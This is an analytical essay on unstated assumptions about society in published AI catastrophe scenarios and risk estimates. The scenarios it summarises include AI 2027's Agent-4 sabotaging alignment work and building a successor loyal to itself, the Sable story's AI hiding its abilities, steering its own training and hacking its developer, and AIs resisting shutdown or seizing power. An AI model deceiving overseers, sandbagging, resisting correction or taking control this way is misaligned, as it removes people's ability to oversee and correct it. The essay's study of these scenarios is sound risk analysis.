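# Hidden Worldview Assumptions in AI Catastrophe Scenarios

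## The scenarios and the idea of a hidden premise

An AI catastrophe scenario describes a sequence of events, starting from present conditions, in which artificial intelligence causes or is used to cause mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have published many of these scenarios, and much of the public argument about AI risk relies on them. These writers usually defend their technical claims at length, such as how fast machines will improve and why training may give them the wrong goals. They give much less defence of the claims about society that their scenarios also depend on, such as how firms compete, what governments can enforce and whether people react to danger.

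*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down the few survivors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same story, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. On Buterin's reading, *AI 2027* assumes, without saying so, that nobody uses that biology to protect people from germs.

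### The scenarios

In a takeover, AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes. The usual cause in these stories is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. The best-known account of a sudden takeover is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) reconstructs the argument from two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence, a machine that outperforms people at practically everything, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computing power and becomes more capable, so it can acquire more power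 more easily and people find it harder to intervene. This repeats until the machine, without any malice, has used up people along with everything else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the same plot in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents their argument that engineers grow today's AI rather than design it, so training shapes a system's drives only indirectly. Evolution similarly favoured people who liked sugar and ended up with people who invented sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. The middle of the book follows Sable, an AI built by an invented company called Galvanic. AI in Context, which made a video version, lists many of the story's details in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable works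 on a set of mathematics problems for sixteen hours across 200,000 processors, reasoning mostly in long strings of numbers rather than English. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproven when the book appeared, but holds back to avoid attention. It arranges its thoughts so that the next day's training will strengthen the ones it wants to keep. Later it breaks into Galvanic to overwrite a smaller sibling model and builds a specialist in biomedicine, and a global pandemic comes in several waves.

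The "race" ending of *AI 2027* is also a takeover, but a slow and bureaucratic one. In 2027 the fictional American company OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4, the model that does most of its research, is sabotaging work on alignment. A whistleblower leaks the memo, the public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a joint oversight committee. With a Chinese rival two months behind, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 wins officials over with good advice and ordinary lobbying. American and Chinese AIs persuade their militaries to begin an arms build-up that produces a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, then negotiate a peace under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 honours the bargain between the AIs but kills the humans when they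 get in the way of its factories. *AI 2027* also has a "slowdown" ending, which starts from the same branching point and in which people keep control.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause great harm, with the AI doing what its user asks. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, starts with a doomsday cultist who asks a superhuman AI for an airborne virus that is as contagious as measles, as lethal as Ebola, and able to spread without symptoms and evade vaccines. Nielsen then considers a sceptic's objections. One is that the AI would refuse, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an existing open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Another is that such cults don't exist, but Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and Japanese police found enough of the nerve agent sarin in its possession to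 kill over four million people. The objection Nielsen rates highest is that institutions would catch up by screening orders for viral sequences, controlling laboratory equipment and using AI themselves. Nielsen replies that this works only if capabilities grow slowly enough for the institutions to adapt.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could seize a state by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would once have needed. Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Military and administrative AI could remove that obstacle. A leader might order systems built to be loyal to one person. A developer might build a secret loyalty into systems that seem law-abiding and that later spread through the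 army and the civil service. Or a few people might keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan the coup. The AI in this scenario can be perfectly obedient, and the danger is that it obeys the people seizing power.

The slow scenarios derive from *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which tells a story in two parts rather than one about a malicious machine that surprises its makers. In the first part, machine learning makes society ever better at pursuing what it can measure: reported crime falls whether or not actual crime does, and profits rise through the manipulation of customers. People gradually lose control of where society is heading, and civilisation ends "with a whimper". In the second part, which ends "with a bang", training also produces systems that seek influence. They behave well until a war or a serious cyberattack leaves society too weak to recover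 from many of them failing at once.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the "whimper" scenario, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any coordinated seizure of power. In this account, firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that hand decisions to AI, and wages shrink as a share of the economy. States funded by taxes on AI profits have little reason to represent citizens whose labour they no longer need. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but stop mattering to economic decisions. In the harsher version, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. The paper argues that people would "not necessarily" notice and stop this, because companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping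 the policies and opinions that might restrain them. It also applies the word "alignment" to economies and states as well as machines, so an institution can become misaligned while every AI inside it follows instructions.

Kasirzadeh calls Bostrom's kind of catastrophe "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller harms weaken society until some shock brings it down. The illustration is set in 2040 and combines harms that society could have survived individually. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of global wealth, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots follow, years of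 disinformation hamper every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

### What makes a premise hidden

An implicit premise is a claim that a scenario needs but either does not state or states without arguing for it. Many implicit premises are of the second kind. For example, Christiano allows that some states may put on the brakes, "but they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". He states this openly, but it relies on a theory of international competition that he does not argue for.

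A premise is load-bearing if denying it stops the scenario or makes it much less likely. The chemical spray in *AI 2027* is not load-bearing, since Consensus-1 could have used something else. The stalled defences probably are, because Buterin argues that even a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a strong position. A review in Lawfare identifies three open questions on which the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first two are the book's declared subject, while the third is largely about society. The book's website gives "We can hope so" as its summary answer to whether a later start would find the world better prepared.

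A hidden premise may be true. In the race ending, Consensus-1 has captured government and the media by 2030, so Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply to Buterin that defences stand still because the AI is running them. That reply would state the premise openly, so a reader could ask how one system came to run every country's defences, but it would not affect whether the premise is true. An openly stated premise can still be wrong, even if its author defends it at length.

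Premises can also belong to a worldview, a set of background beliefs about how the world works, what counts as evidence and what matters, which a person brings to many questions. In the Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel describes reading two camps in turn, one that expects superintelligence to kill everybody and one that expects AI to be a normal technology, like electricity. The experience was like looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck, because each view made the other hard to see. Samuel explains that a worldview's assumptions, evidence, ways of interpreting evidence and values fit together so closely that an outsider struggles to spot a faulty part, and the whole looks more plausible than it is. Nielsen also traces expert disagreement to sincerely held assumptions, and finds the usual explanation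 from self-interest too glib, because many of the worried have passed up fortunes and sceptics also have an interest in surviving.

Critics of the scenarios often object that they assume technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, separates a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, from a weak one, in which society pushes back but technical momentum is still the main influence. Jedlička finds determinism in both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, because their scenarios are full of feedback, but only of the kind that makes things worse. Jedlička uses the term for a method of building scenarios as well as for a doctrine. The distinction is fair, since an author can write a scenario in which technology drives events without believing that history works that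 way.

### Forecasts, warnings and planning exercises

How much an omitted part of society matters depends on the scenario's purpose. A forecast estimates what will probably happen, so every omitted obstacle makes its probability too high. A warning only has to describe a route that could really occur. A planning exercise fixes some conditions to see what follows from the rest. Jedlička criticises Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of runaway self-improvement, which "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. That assumption is reasonable in a planning exercise but very strong in a forecast.

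*AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, is part forecast and part war game. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", but it also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and compares itself to the US military's gaming out of a war over Taiwan. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI at the time of publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. A later scenario from the group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, says that the course of events depends more on how fast AI improves once it takes off than on when that happens. If so, a late start would leave most of the plot intact, but a competent defender might change much of it.

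Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to forecast the details. They answer the question *Why did you pick this setup?* by writing that the story "arbitrarily follows one route among many" and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They deliberately chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" version of Sable's expansion, and made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge. AI Frontiers reports that they call the details "hard calls" and the ending an "easy call", much as anyone can predict that a strong chess engine will beat a human without predicting its moves. A flaw in the pandemic plot therefore does not refute the book. But if every route leads to the same end, the premise that makes them converge must hold on all of them, including those with several rival AIs, a prepared government or a frightened public, so it cannot be defended as an arbitrary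 detail of one story.

### Five premises

Five premises recur across these scenarios. The first is that AI systems are goal-directed, meaning that they pursue their own goals across many situations. The second is that competition is inescapable, so any firm or state that slows down is overtaken by one that does not. The third concerns state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example by taxing, inspecting and enforcing. Most scenarios work only if this capacity is too weak to prevent the catastrophe. The fourth is dependence on human labour, meaning that institutions serve people only while they need people's work. The fifth is human passivity, meaning that people either fail to notice what is happening or notice and do nothing that works.

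In the table, a premise is "needed" if the plot stops or becomes much less likely without it, "helpful" if it makes the plot easier but the plot could happen another way, and "not needed" if the plot works just as well without it. Several entries are debatable. The race ending needs competition because the case for continuing with Agent-4 relies on the Chinese rival being two months behind. It also needs passivity, because the public backlash changes nothing. Weak government is only helpful to it, since the slowdown ending starts with the same government and turns out differently. Coups reverse the weak-government premise, because a strong state is more useful to whoever captures it. They also don't need competition, which would tend to spread the crucial capabilities among more actors. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes mass unemployment as a source of instability, but its institutions still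 need the people they fail.

| Scenario | Goal-directed AI | Inescapable competition | State capacity | Dependence on human labour | Human passivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover (Bostrom; Yudkowsky and Soares) | Needed | Helpful | Helpful (weak state) | Not needed | Helpful |
| Race ending of *AI 2027* | Needed | Needed | Helpful (weak state) | Not needed | Needed |
| Mass-casualty misuse (Nielsen) | Not needed | Helpful | Needed (weak state) | Not needed | Helpful |
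| AI-enabled coup (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful (strong state) | Needed | Helpful |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Not needed | Needed | Needed (weak state) | Needed | Needed |
| Accumulation of smaller harms (Kasirzadeh) | Not needed | Helpful | Needed (weak state) | Not needed | Needed |

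## Ways to find a premise and measure its weight

A negation test shows whether a scenario depends on a premise. The analyst writes the plot as a chain of events and asks what must be true of the world for each event to lead to the next. The analyst then replaces one of these claims with its most plausible alternative and works out what would happen if the characters still acted sensibly. The scenario depends on the original claim if they no longer reach the same catastrophe, or reach it only through a string of coincidences.

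The two endings of *AI 2027* are a test of this kind because they diverge at the oversight committee's vote on Agent-4. The race ending depends on what leads six of the ten members to vote to continue. If the Chinese rival were two years behind instead of two months, those members would lose their main argument. A public backlash strong enough to change two votes might also change the outcome.

The result of replacing a premise depends on which alternative the analyst chooses. The alternative to "governments cannot control AI companies" could be a government that can hold back three companies for a year, rather than one that controls everything. That limited power would prevent some scenarios and make no difference to others. Premises can also substitute for one another. Suppose an AI system could get robots either by persuading officials or by hacking factories. The story still works if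 only one of these routes is blocked, so an analyst who removes one premise at a time will not discover that the story needs at least one of them. A determined author can also rescue almost any story by adding another event. This is fair, but the new event's premises need testing too.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

Military planners have a more formal version called Assumption-Based Planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed for the US Army. Dewar later described it at length in a 2002 book of the same name. Planners start with an existing plan and identify the assumptions behind it. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force them to change the plan substantially. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. A shipping company's plans may rely both on the sea staying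 navigable and on a particular canal staying open, but only the assumption about the canal is vulnerable enough to worry about.

Once planners know which assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show that an assumption is beginning to fail. They also prepare shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions in case it fails anyway.

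Planners want a plan's load-bearing assumptions to hold, but people living through a catastrophe scenario would want at least one of its load-bearing assumptions to fail. A vulnerable premise therefore marks a place where people might intervene. Signposts also make it possible to test a scenario before the catastrophe arrives. For example, if competition is inescapable, a developer that delays a model for safety reasons should lose customers, investors or staff to its rivals, and an observer can check whether it does.

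Dewar's method sorts assumptions but doesn't show how likely each is to hold. Estimating these probabilities is harder than it looks, partly because a good story distorts people's sense of what is likely.

### Why a detailed story can seem likelier than a bare claim

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) how easily people break this rule. In their best-known experiment, participants read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken, a former philosophy student and very concerned about discrimination. Of 142 undergraduates, 85 per cent thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

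A less famous experiment in the same paper is closer to the AI case. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the two events together. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, whereas people asked about the suspension alone had to think of one themselves.

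A reader of an AI scenario is in much the same position. The sixteen hours and 200,000 processors in the story of Sable make it vivid, but each adds a condition that must hold for the story to come true. This is not evidence that the scenarios are false, and detail can even correct a mistake. Analysts who had not thought of Poland probably put the chance of a diplomatic break too low, and learning of a way it could happen should have raised their estimate. But their estimate for the break alone must then be at least as high as their estimate for the story that includes it.

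The wording of a question also affects the answer. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of a hundred instead, only 25 per cent did. Someone reading a catastrophe scenario could similarly ask in how many of a hundred futures each event occurs, and could ask the same about a reassuring story in which a small accident frightens governments into signing a treaty that works.

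### Carlsmith's calculation

A common protection against being carried along by a story is to give each step its own probability. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for takeover by AI systems that pursue power against their makers' wishes. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. The argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true, and the deadline for everything is 2070. Multiplying them gives

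0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. The table gives the premises in order and works out what the total would be if each in turn were certain.

| Premise | Probability | Total if this premise were certain | Claims about human response inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% | None |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% | Little |
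| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% | Testing, regulation, liability and fear of a backlash put people off risky systems |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | People learn from earlier and smaller incidents |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% | People contain the damage and correct its causes |
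| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | None |

All six premises are equally load-bearing under the negation test, since setting any of them to zero makes the total zero. But Carlsmith is more certain of some than others. Setting the last premise to 1 would barely change the total, while setting either of the 0.40 premises to 1 raises it to about 13 per cent, and setting both to 1 raises it to 32 per cent. Carlsmith's total is therefore low mostly because he thinks that systems safe enough in practice may not be so hard to build, and that serious damage may stop short of a complete loss of control.

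Neither is purely technical. Under premise 3, Carlsmith expects economic and social backlash, regulation, liability and the threat of personal harm to make decision-makers wary of systems they can't vouch for. The main doubt about premise 4 is that people will first see a good number of "warning shots", lesser incidents in which weaker systems misbehave and get caught. The premise therefore requires that nobody responded to them adequately. But Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change, and expects the less responsible developers to put pressure on the rest. Premise 5 leaves room for the world to mount an effective response after a trillion dollars of damage.

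Three of the six numbers therefore combine claims about state capacity, competition and human passivity with claims about machines. If premises 4 and 5 were both certain, as they might be if people never responded, the total would be about 20 per cent. The comparison overstates how much human response lowers the estimate, because the same two numbers also allow for the limits of the AI systems. Two readers could each assign 40 per cent to premise 5 for opposite reasons, one expecting formidable machines and competent governments, the other mediocre machines and incompetent governments. Although their estimates matched, they would disagree about nearly every way to reduce the risk.

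Carlsmith's estimates were tentative. Using low and high values for every premise gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on mood. In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent without specifying which premises had changed, though doubling one of the 0.40 probabilities would be enough. Carlsmith also invited readers with other views on AI progress to substitute their own probability for the first premise. Treating such systems as certain to be feasible by 2070, and keeping the other original figures, gives a total of nearly 8 per cent.

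### Where multiplication misleads

Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier premises into account, which is hard to do in one's head. Suppose, purely for illustration, that governments are equally likely to turn out competent or hopeless at handling AI. If they are competent, premise 4 has a 40 per cent chance and premise 5 a 10 per cent chance. If they are hopeless, the chances are 90 and 70 per cent. The averages are 65 and 40 per cent, which are Carlsmith's figures. But premise 5 comes up only after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, which is much more likely under hopeless governments. Given that damage, the chance that governments are hopeless rises from 50 to 69 per cent, and the chance of premise 5 rises from 40 to about 52 per cent. The overall probability becomes 6.6 per cent instead of 5.1.

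Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities and warned about this error, and he may have avoided it, but a reader who estimates the six probabilities one at a time probably won't. The example also shows why a hidden premise about society is especially damaging in a calculation like this, because it can raise or lower several factors together.

The number of premises also affects the result. Many people hesitate to assign a probability above 90 per cent, and ten premises at 90 per cent each multiply to 35 per cent, however strong the case for each. As a check, Carlsmith recast the six-premise argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The check is weak, as Carlsmith more or less admits, because someone who has spent months thinking in six premises is likely to make the three-premise version agree.

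A larger problem is that multiplying the premises' probabilities covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound, since power-seeking systems could bring about a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure also leaves out scenarios that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. Three independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give a 14 per cent chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. If the same competent government could block all three, they would tend to fail together and the combined figure would be lower. Correlation between premises raises the probability of a single route, while correlation between routes lowers the probability that at least one leads to catastrophe, so an estimate that ignores both could be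 too high or too low.

Some critics think the form of Carlsmith's argument lowers its estimate of the risk. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith should ask how the world might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid a catastrophe. The review likens this to a concern of Nate Soares, that it may be more natural to think of the risk as disjunctive, with many separate ways for things to go wrong. On that view, survival depends on a long chain of conditions. If it needed six things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of survival would be 26 per cent. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* wrote that a 5 per cent risk means being 95 per cent sure that no such disaster will happen before 2070, which "seems like an awful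 lot of confidence".

Both framings are legitimate, and we can't choose between them by arithmetic. Anyone who says that catastrophe is the default has to show that the six things are necessary, just as Carlsmith has to show that the six premises are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a sensible compromise. It treats misaligned systems, deliberate misuse, failures inside organisations and competitive deployment as separate routes, and it doesn't multiply one set of factors for all of them, because the factors that matter differ by route. An AI system's autonomy is central to a takeover, but a person can do severe harm with a system that has very little. Each link within a route needs its own evidence, and proving that AI could cause a disaster doesn't prove that nobody could recover from it. Breaking an essential link makes that route safer, but the other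 routes still need checking before we can draw a conclusion about the overall risk.

### Which premises go unstated

These methods work only if someone has already noticed the premise. Two recent studies looked at how much people leave out, one in academic papers and the other in conversation.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the peer-reviewed literature on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 233 records. After removing duplicates and screening first the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 81 papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a common coding sheet. Among other things, they looked for the material, institutional and economic conditions that each imagined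 future would need.

The reviewers found almost no starting conditions such as conflict over chips, financial bubbles, climate costs or the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands. Most papers treat AI as a self-contained agent whose abilities keep growing. Among the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad discusses physical and economic bottlenecks on AI progress, and a paper by Leggett compares an uncontrollable AI with a market economy whose overriding goal is a return on capital.

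The finding supports the suspicion that writers on AI catastrophe neglect society, but it comes from a rather unrepresentative part of their work. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and their databases leave most of that material out. The selection would have excluded *What failure looks like* because it is a blog post, and the search came too early for *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment*, both from 2025 and both full of firms, voters and governments. The search terms favour papers about extinction and loss of control over papers that reach a similar end through labour markets or democracy. The reviewers describe the main pattern in words ("almost no contribution") without giving a count, and they openly dislike the literature, parts of which they call "quasi-messianic". An omission also does not show that the missing condition matters,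 since a paper on whether a certain kind of training produces deceptive systems can reasonably ignore inflation.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features interviews, often two or three hours long, with researchers, executives and other public figures. The September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then divided the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the two versions and settled on a final one. The models sorted premises into five types: present or past facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. They identified 1,943 conclusions, each typically resting on four to seven premises.

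For 76 per cent of the conclusions, the argument needed at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers stated 95 per cent of their forecasts and 91 per cent of their facts, but only 68 per cent of their causal premises, 60 per cent of their definitions and 57 per cent of their value judgements. Listeners therefore hear mainly what has happened and what will happen, and have to infer much of the reasoning about why. Premises such as "any firm that slows down loses its market" are causal claims of this kind.

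An unstated premise can still be a strong one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the podcast that guaranteeing a superintelligence's safety forever would mean writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The models supplied the missing step, that no complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Yampolskiy presumably left it out because few people would dispute it.

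The 76 per cent figure depends on a language model filling gaps in the arguments, on the assumption that every speaker meant to be coherent. Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation. But the students worked from the models' summaries of the interviews, so they would not have noticed errors in those summaries. An argument can also be completed in more than one way, so a different model or a less charitable interpretation might supply different premises and produce another percentage.

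### Which premises divide people

Opposing arguments can depend on the same hidden premise without anyone disputing it, so the podcast study also looked for where such arguments diverge. For existential risk, it paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. It then used models to identify root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. Causal claims made up 40 per cent of the roots but only 29 per cent of the premises, and forecasts made up 26 per cent of the roots but 11 per cent of the premises. Facts made up 19 per cent of the roots, compared with 39 per cent of the premises, and values made up only 11 per cent of the roots. The human check covered the extraction of arguments but not this later stage, so these figures depend more on the models' judgement.

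Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, have such a disagreement. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail, and points out that people have found countermeasures after every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that an existential disaster allows no second attempt. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether an ecosystem of well-behaved AI systems could make a serious failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to irrecoverable failures. The last two questions are as much about how societies cope with harm as about AI.

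*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find out whether direct argument could resolve some of the disagreement about AI risk. The institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in short-range forecasting. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. Participants read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

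The two camps began with median estimates of 0.10 per cent and 25 per cent for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They finished at 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates, and especially for those that would be settled by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much each answer would change the estimate, weighted by how likely that answer was. In one example, a worried participant starts with an estimate of 25 per cent and considers an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening. The estimate falls to 6.2 per cent if the event happens and rises to 29.7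 per cent if it doesn't. This weighting resembles Dewar's insistence that an assumption be vulnerable as well as load-bearing, since examining a premise is of little use if nobody expects it to fail, even if its failure would change the estimate a great deal.

The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute remarks that when people disagree this much, no single question is likely to greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one could, they would already disagree less.

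Most of the gap came from longer-range expectations, and the researchers list four main drivers:

- how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain
- how commonly AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how adequately society will respond to the danger

Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outdo humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, to a set of severe outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population through misalignment,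 and widespread misery.

These expectations rested on different worldviews. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The worried group gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics distrusted such arguments and wanted demonstrations. Someone with the sceptics' habits will discount any long scenario before examining its premises, and Tversky and Kahneman's results give some support for doing so.

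A probability estimate can depend on an unstated premise about society. One worried participant moved from 21 to 18 per cent after thinking harder about regulation, and admitted to having largely left it out of the original model. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Before then, some of these specialists had given precise-looking probabilities of catastrophe that assumed a weaker response than the one that occurred.

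There is reason for some caution about these numbers. The institute picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, and it found the worried ones mainly through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, so the medians don't measure how common either view is among experts. They also date from the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 had just come out. In the institute's previous tournament, the superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

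## Agency: AI systems as pursuers of goals

The Forecasting Research Institute's two camps disagreed about how commonly AI systems will develop dangerous goals, and people can disagree about that for quite different reasons. An AI system might have a goal and drop it when the task ends, or have a lasting goal that gives it no use for power. Takeover scenarios usually run four claims together:

- AI systems have goals, meaning that they adjust what they do to circumstances so as to bring about a particular result.
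- The goals are stable and reach far into the future, so a system still pursues them next year and in situations unlike its training.
- Pursuing the goals favours gaining power, including power over people.
- Many copies of a system act as one.

A takeover by a single system requires lasting goals that favour gaining power, since the plan takes years to carry out. Usually the system and its successors must also share those goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 hands its project on to Agent-5, and if Agent-5 had pursued a different aim, the story would have been about rival machines. Christiano's "bang" requires less, because his influence-seeking systems need no common plan and only have to fail during the same crisis.

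Gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to have goals beyond their current task. If a firm replaces its accountants because software is cheaper, the accountants lose their influence whether or not the software keeps any memory from one day to the next. In misuse, the goal belongs to the user. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats misuse and misaligned goals as separate pathways to extinction, with different assumptions about what AI can do. Only some coup scenarios assume that machine goals are stable. An obedient military AI needs no aims of its own, but a developer who plants a secret loyalty is relying on it to survive further training and years of service.

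### From goals to power

The idea that joins goals to power is instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2008 and Bostrom developed. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps with something else, as a driver wants petrol. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in roughly these steps:

1. People can't specify exactly what they want an AI to do, so it ends up with a goal that differs from theirs. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and found that this included his food.
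2. Whatever the goal is, some things help with it, such as staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, thinking better and having more resources.
3. An AI that can improve its own intelligence does so repeatedly, and soon far surpasses people.
4. People notice that it isn't doing what they meant, and try to switch it off or change its goal. It resists, because either would stop it from achieving the goal it has now.
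5. It wins, because it can anticipate and counter whatever people try.

The second step seems to require almost no knowledge of the goal, so a forecaster could predict a good deal about what a future AI will do without knowing what it will want. Bostrom wrote that achieving some instrumental values would help with many goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents.

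In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to the word "implying" because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him do many things, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, since the attempt would take too much time and might well fail.

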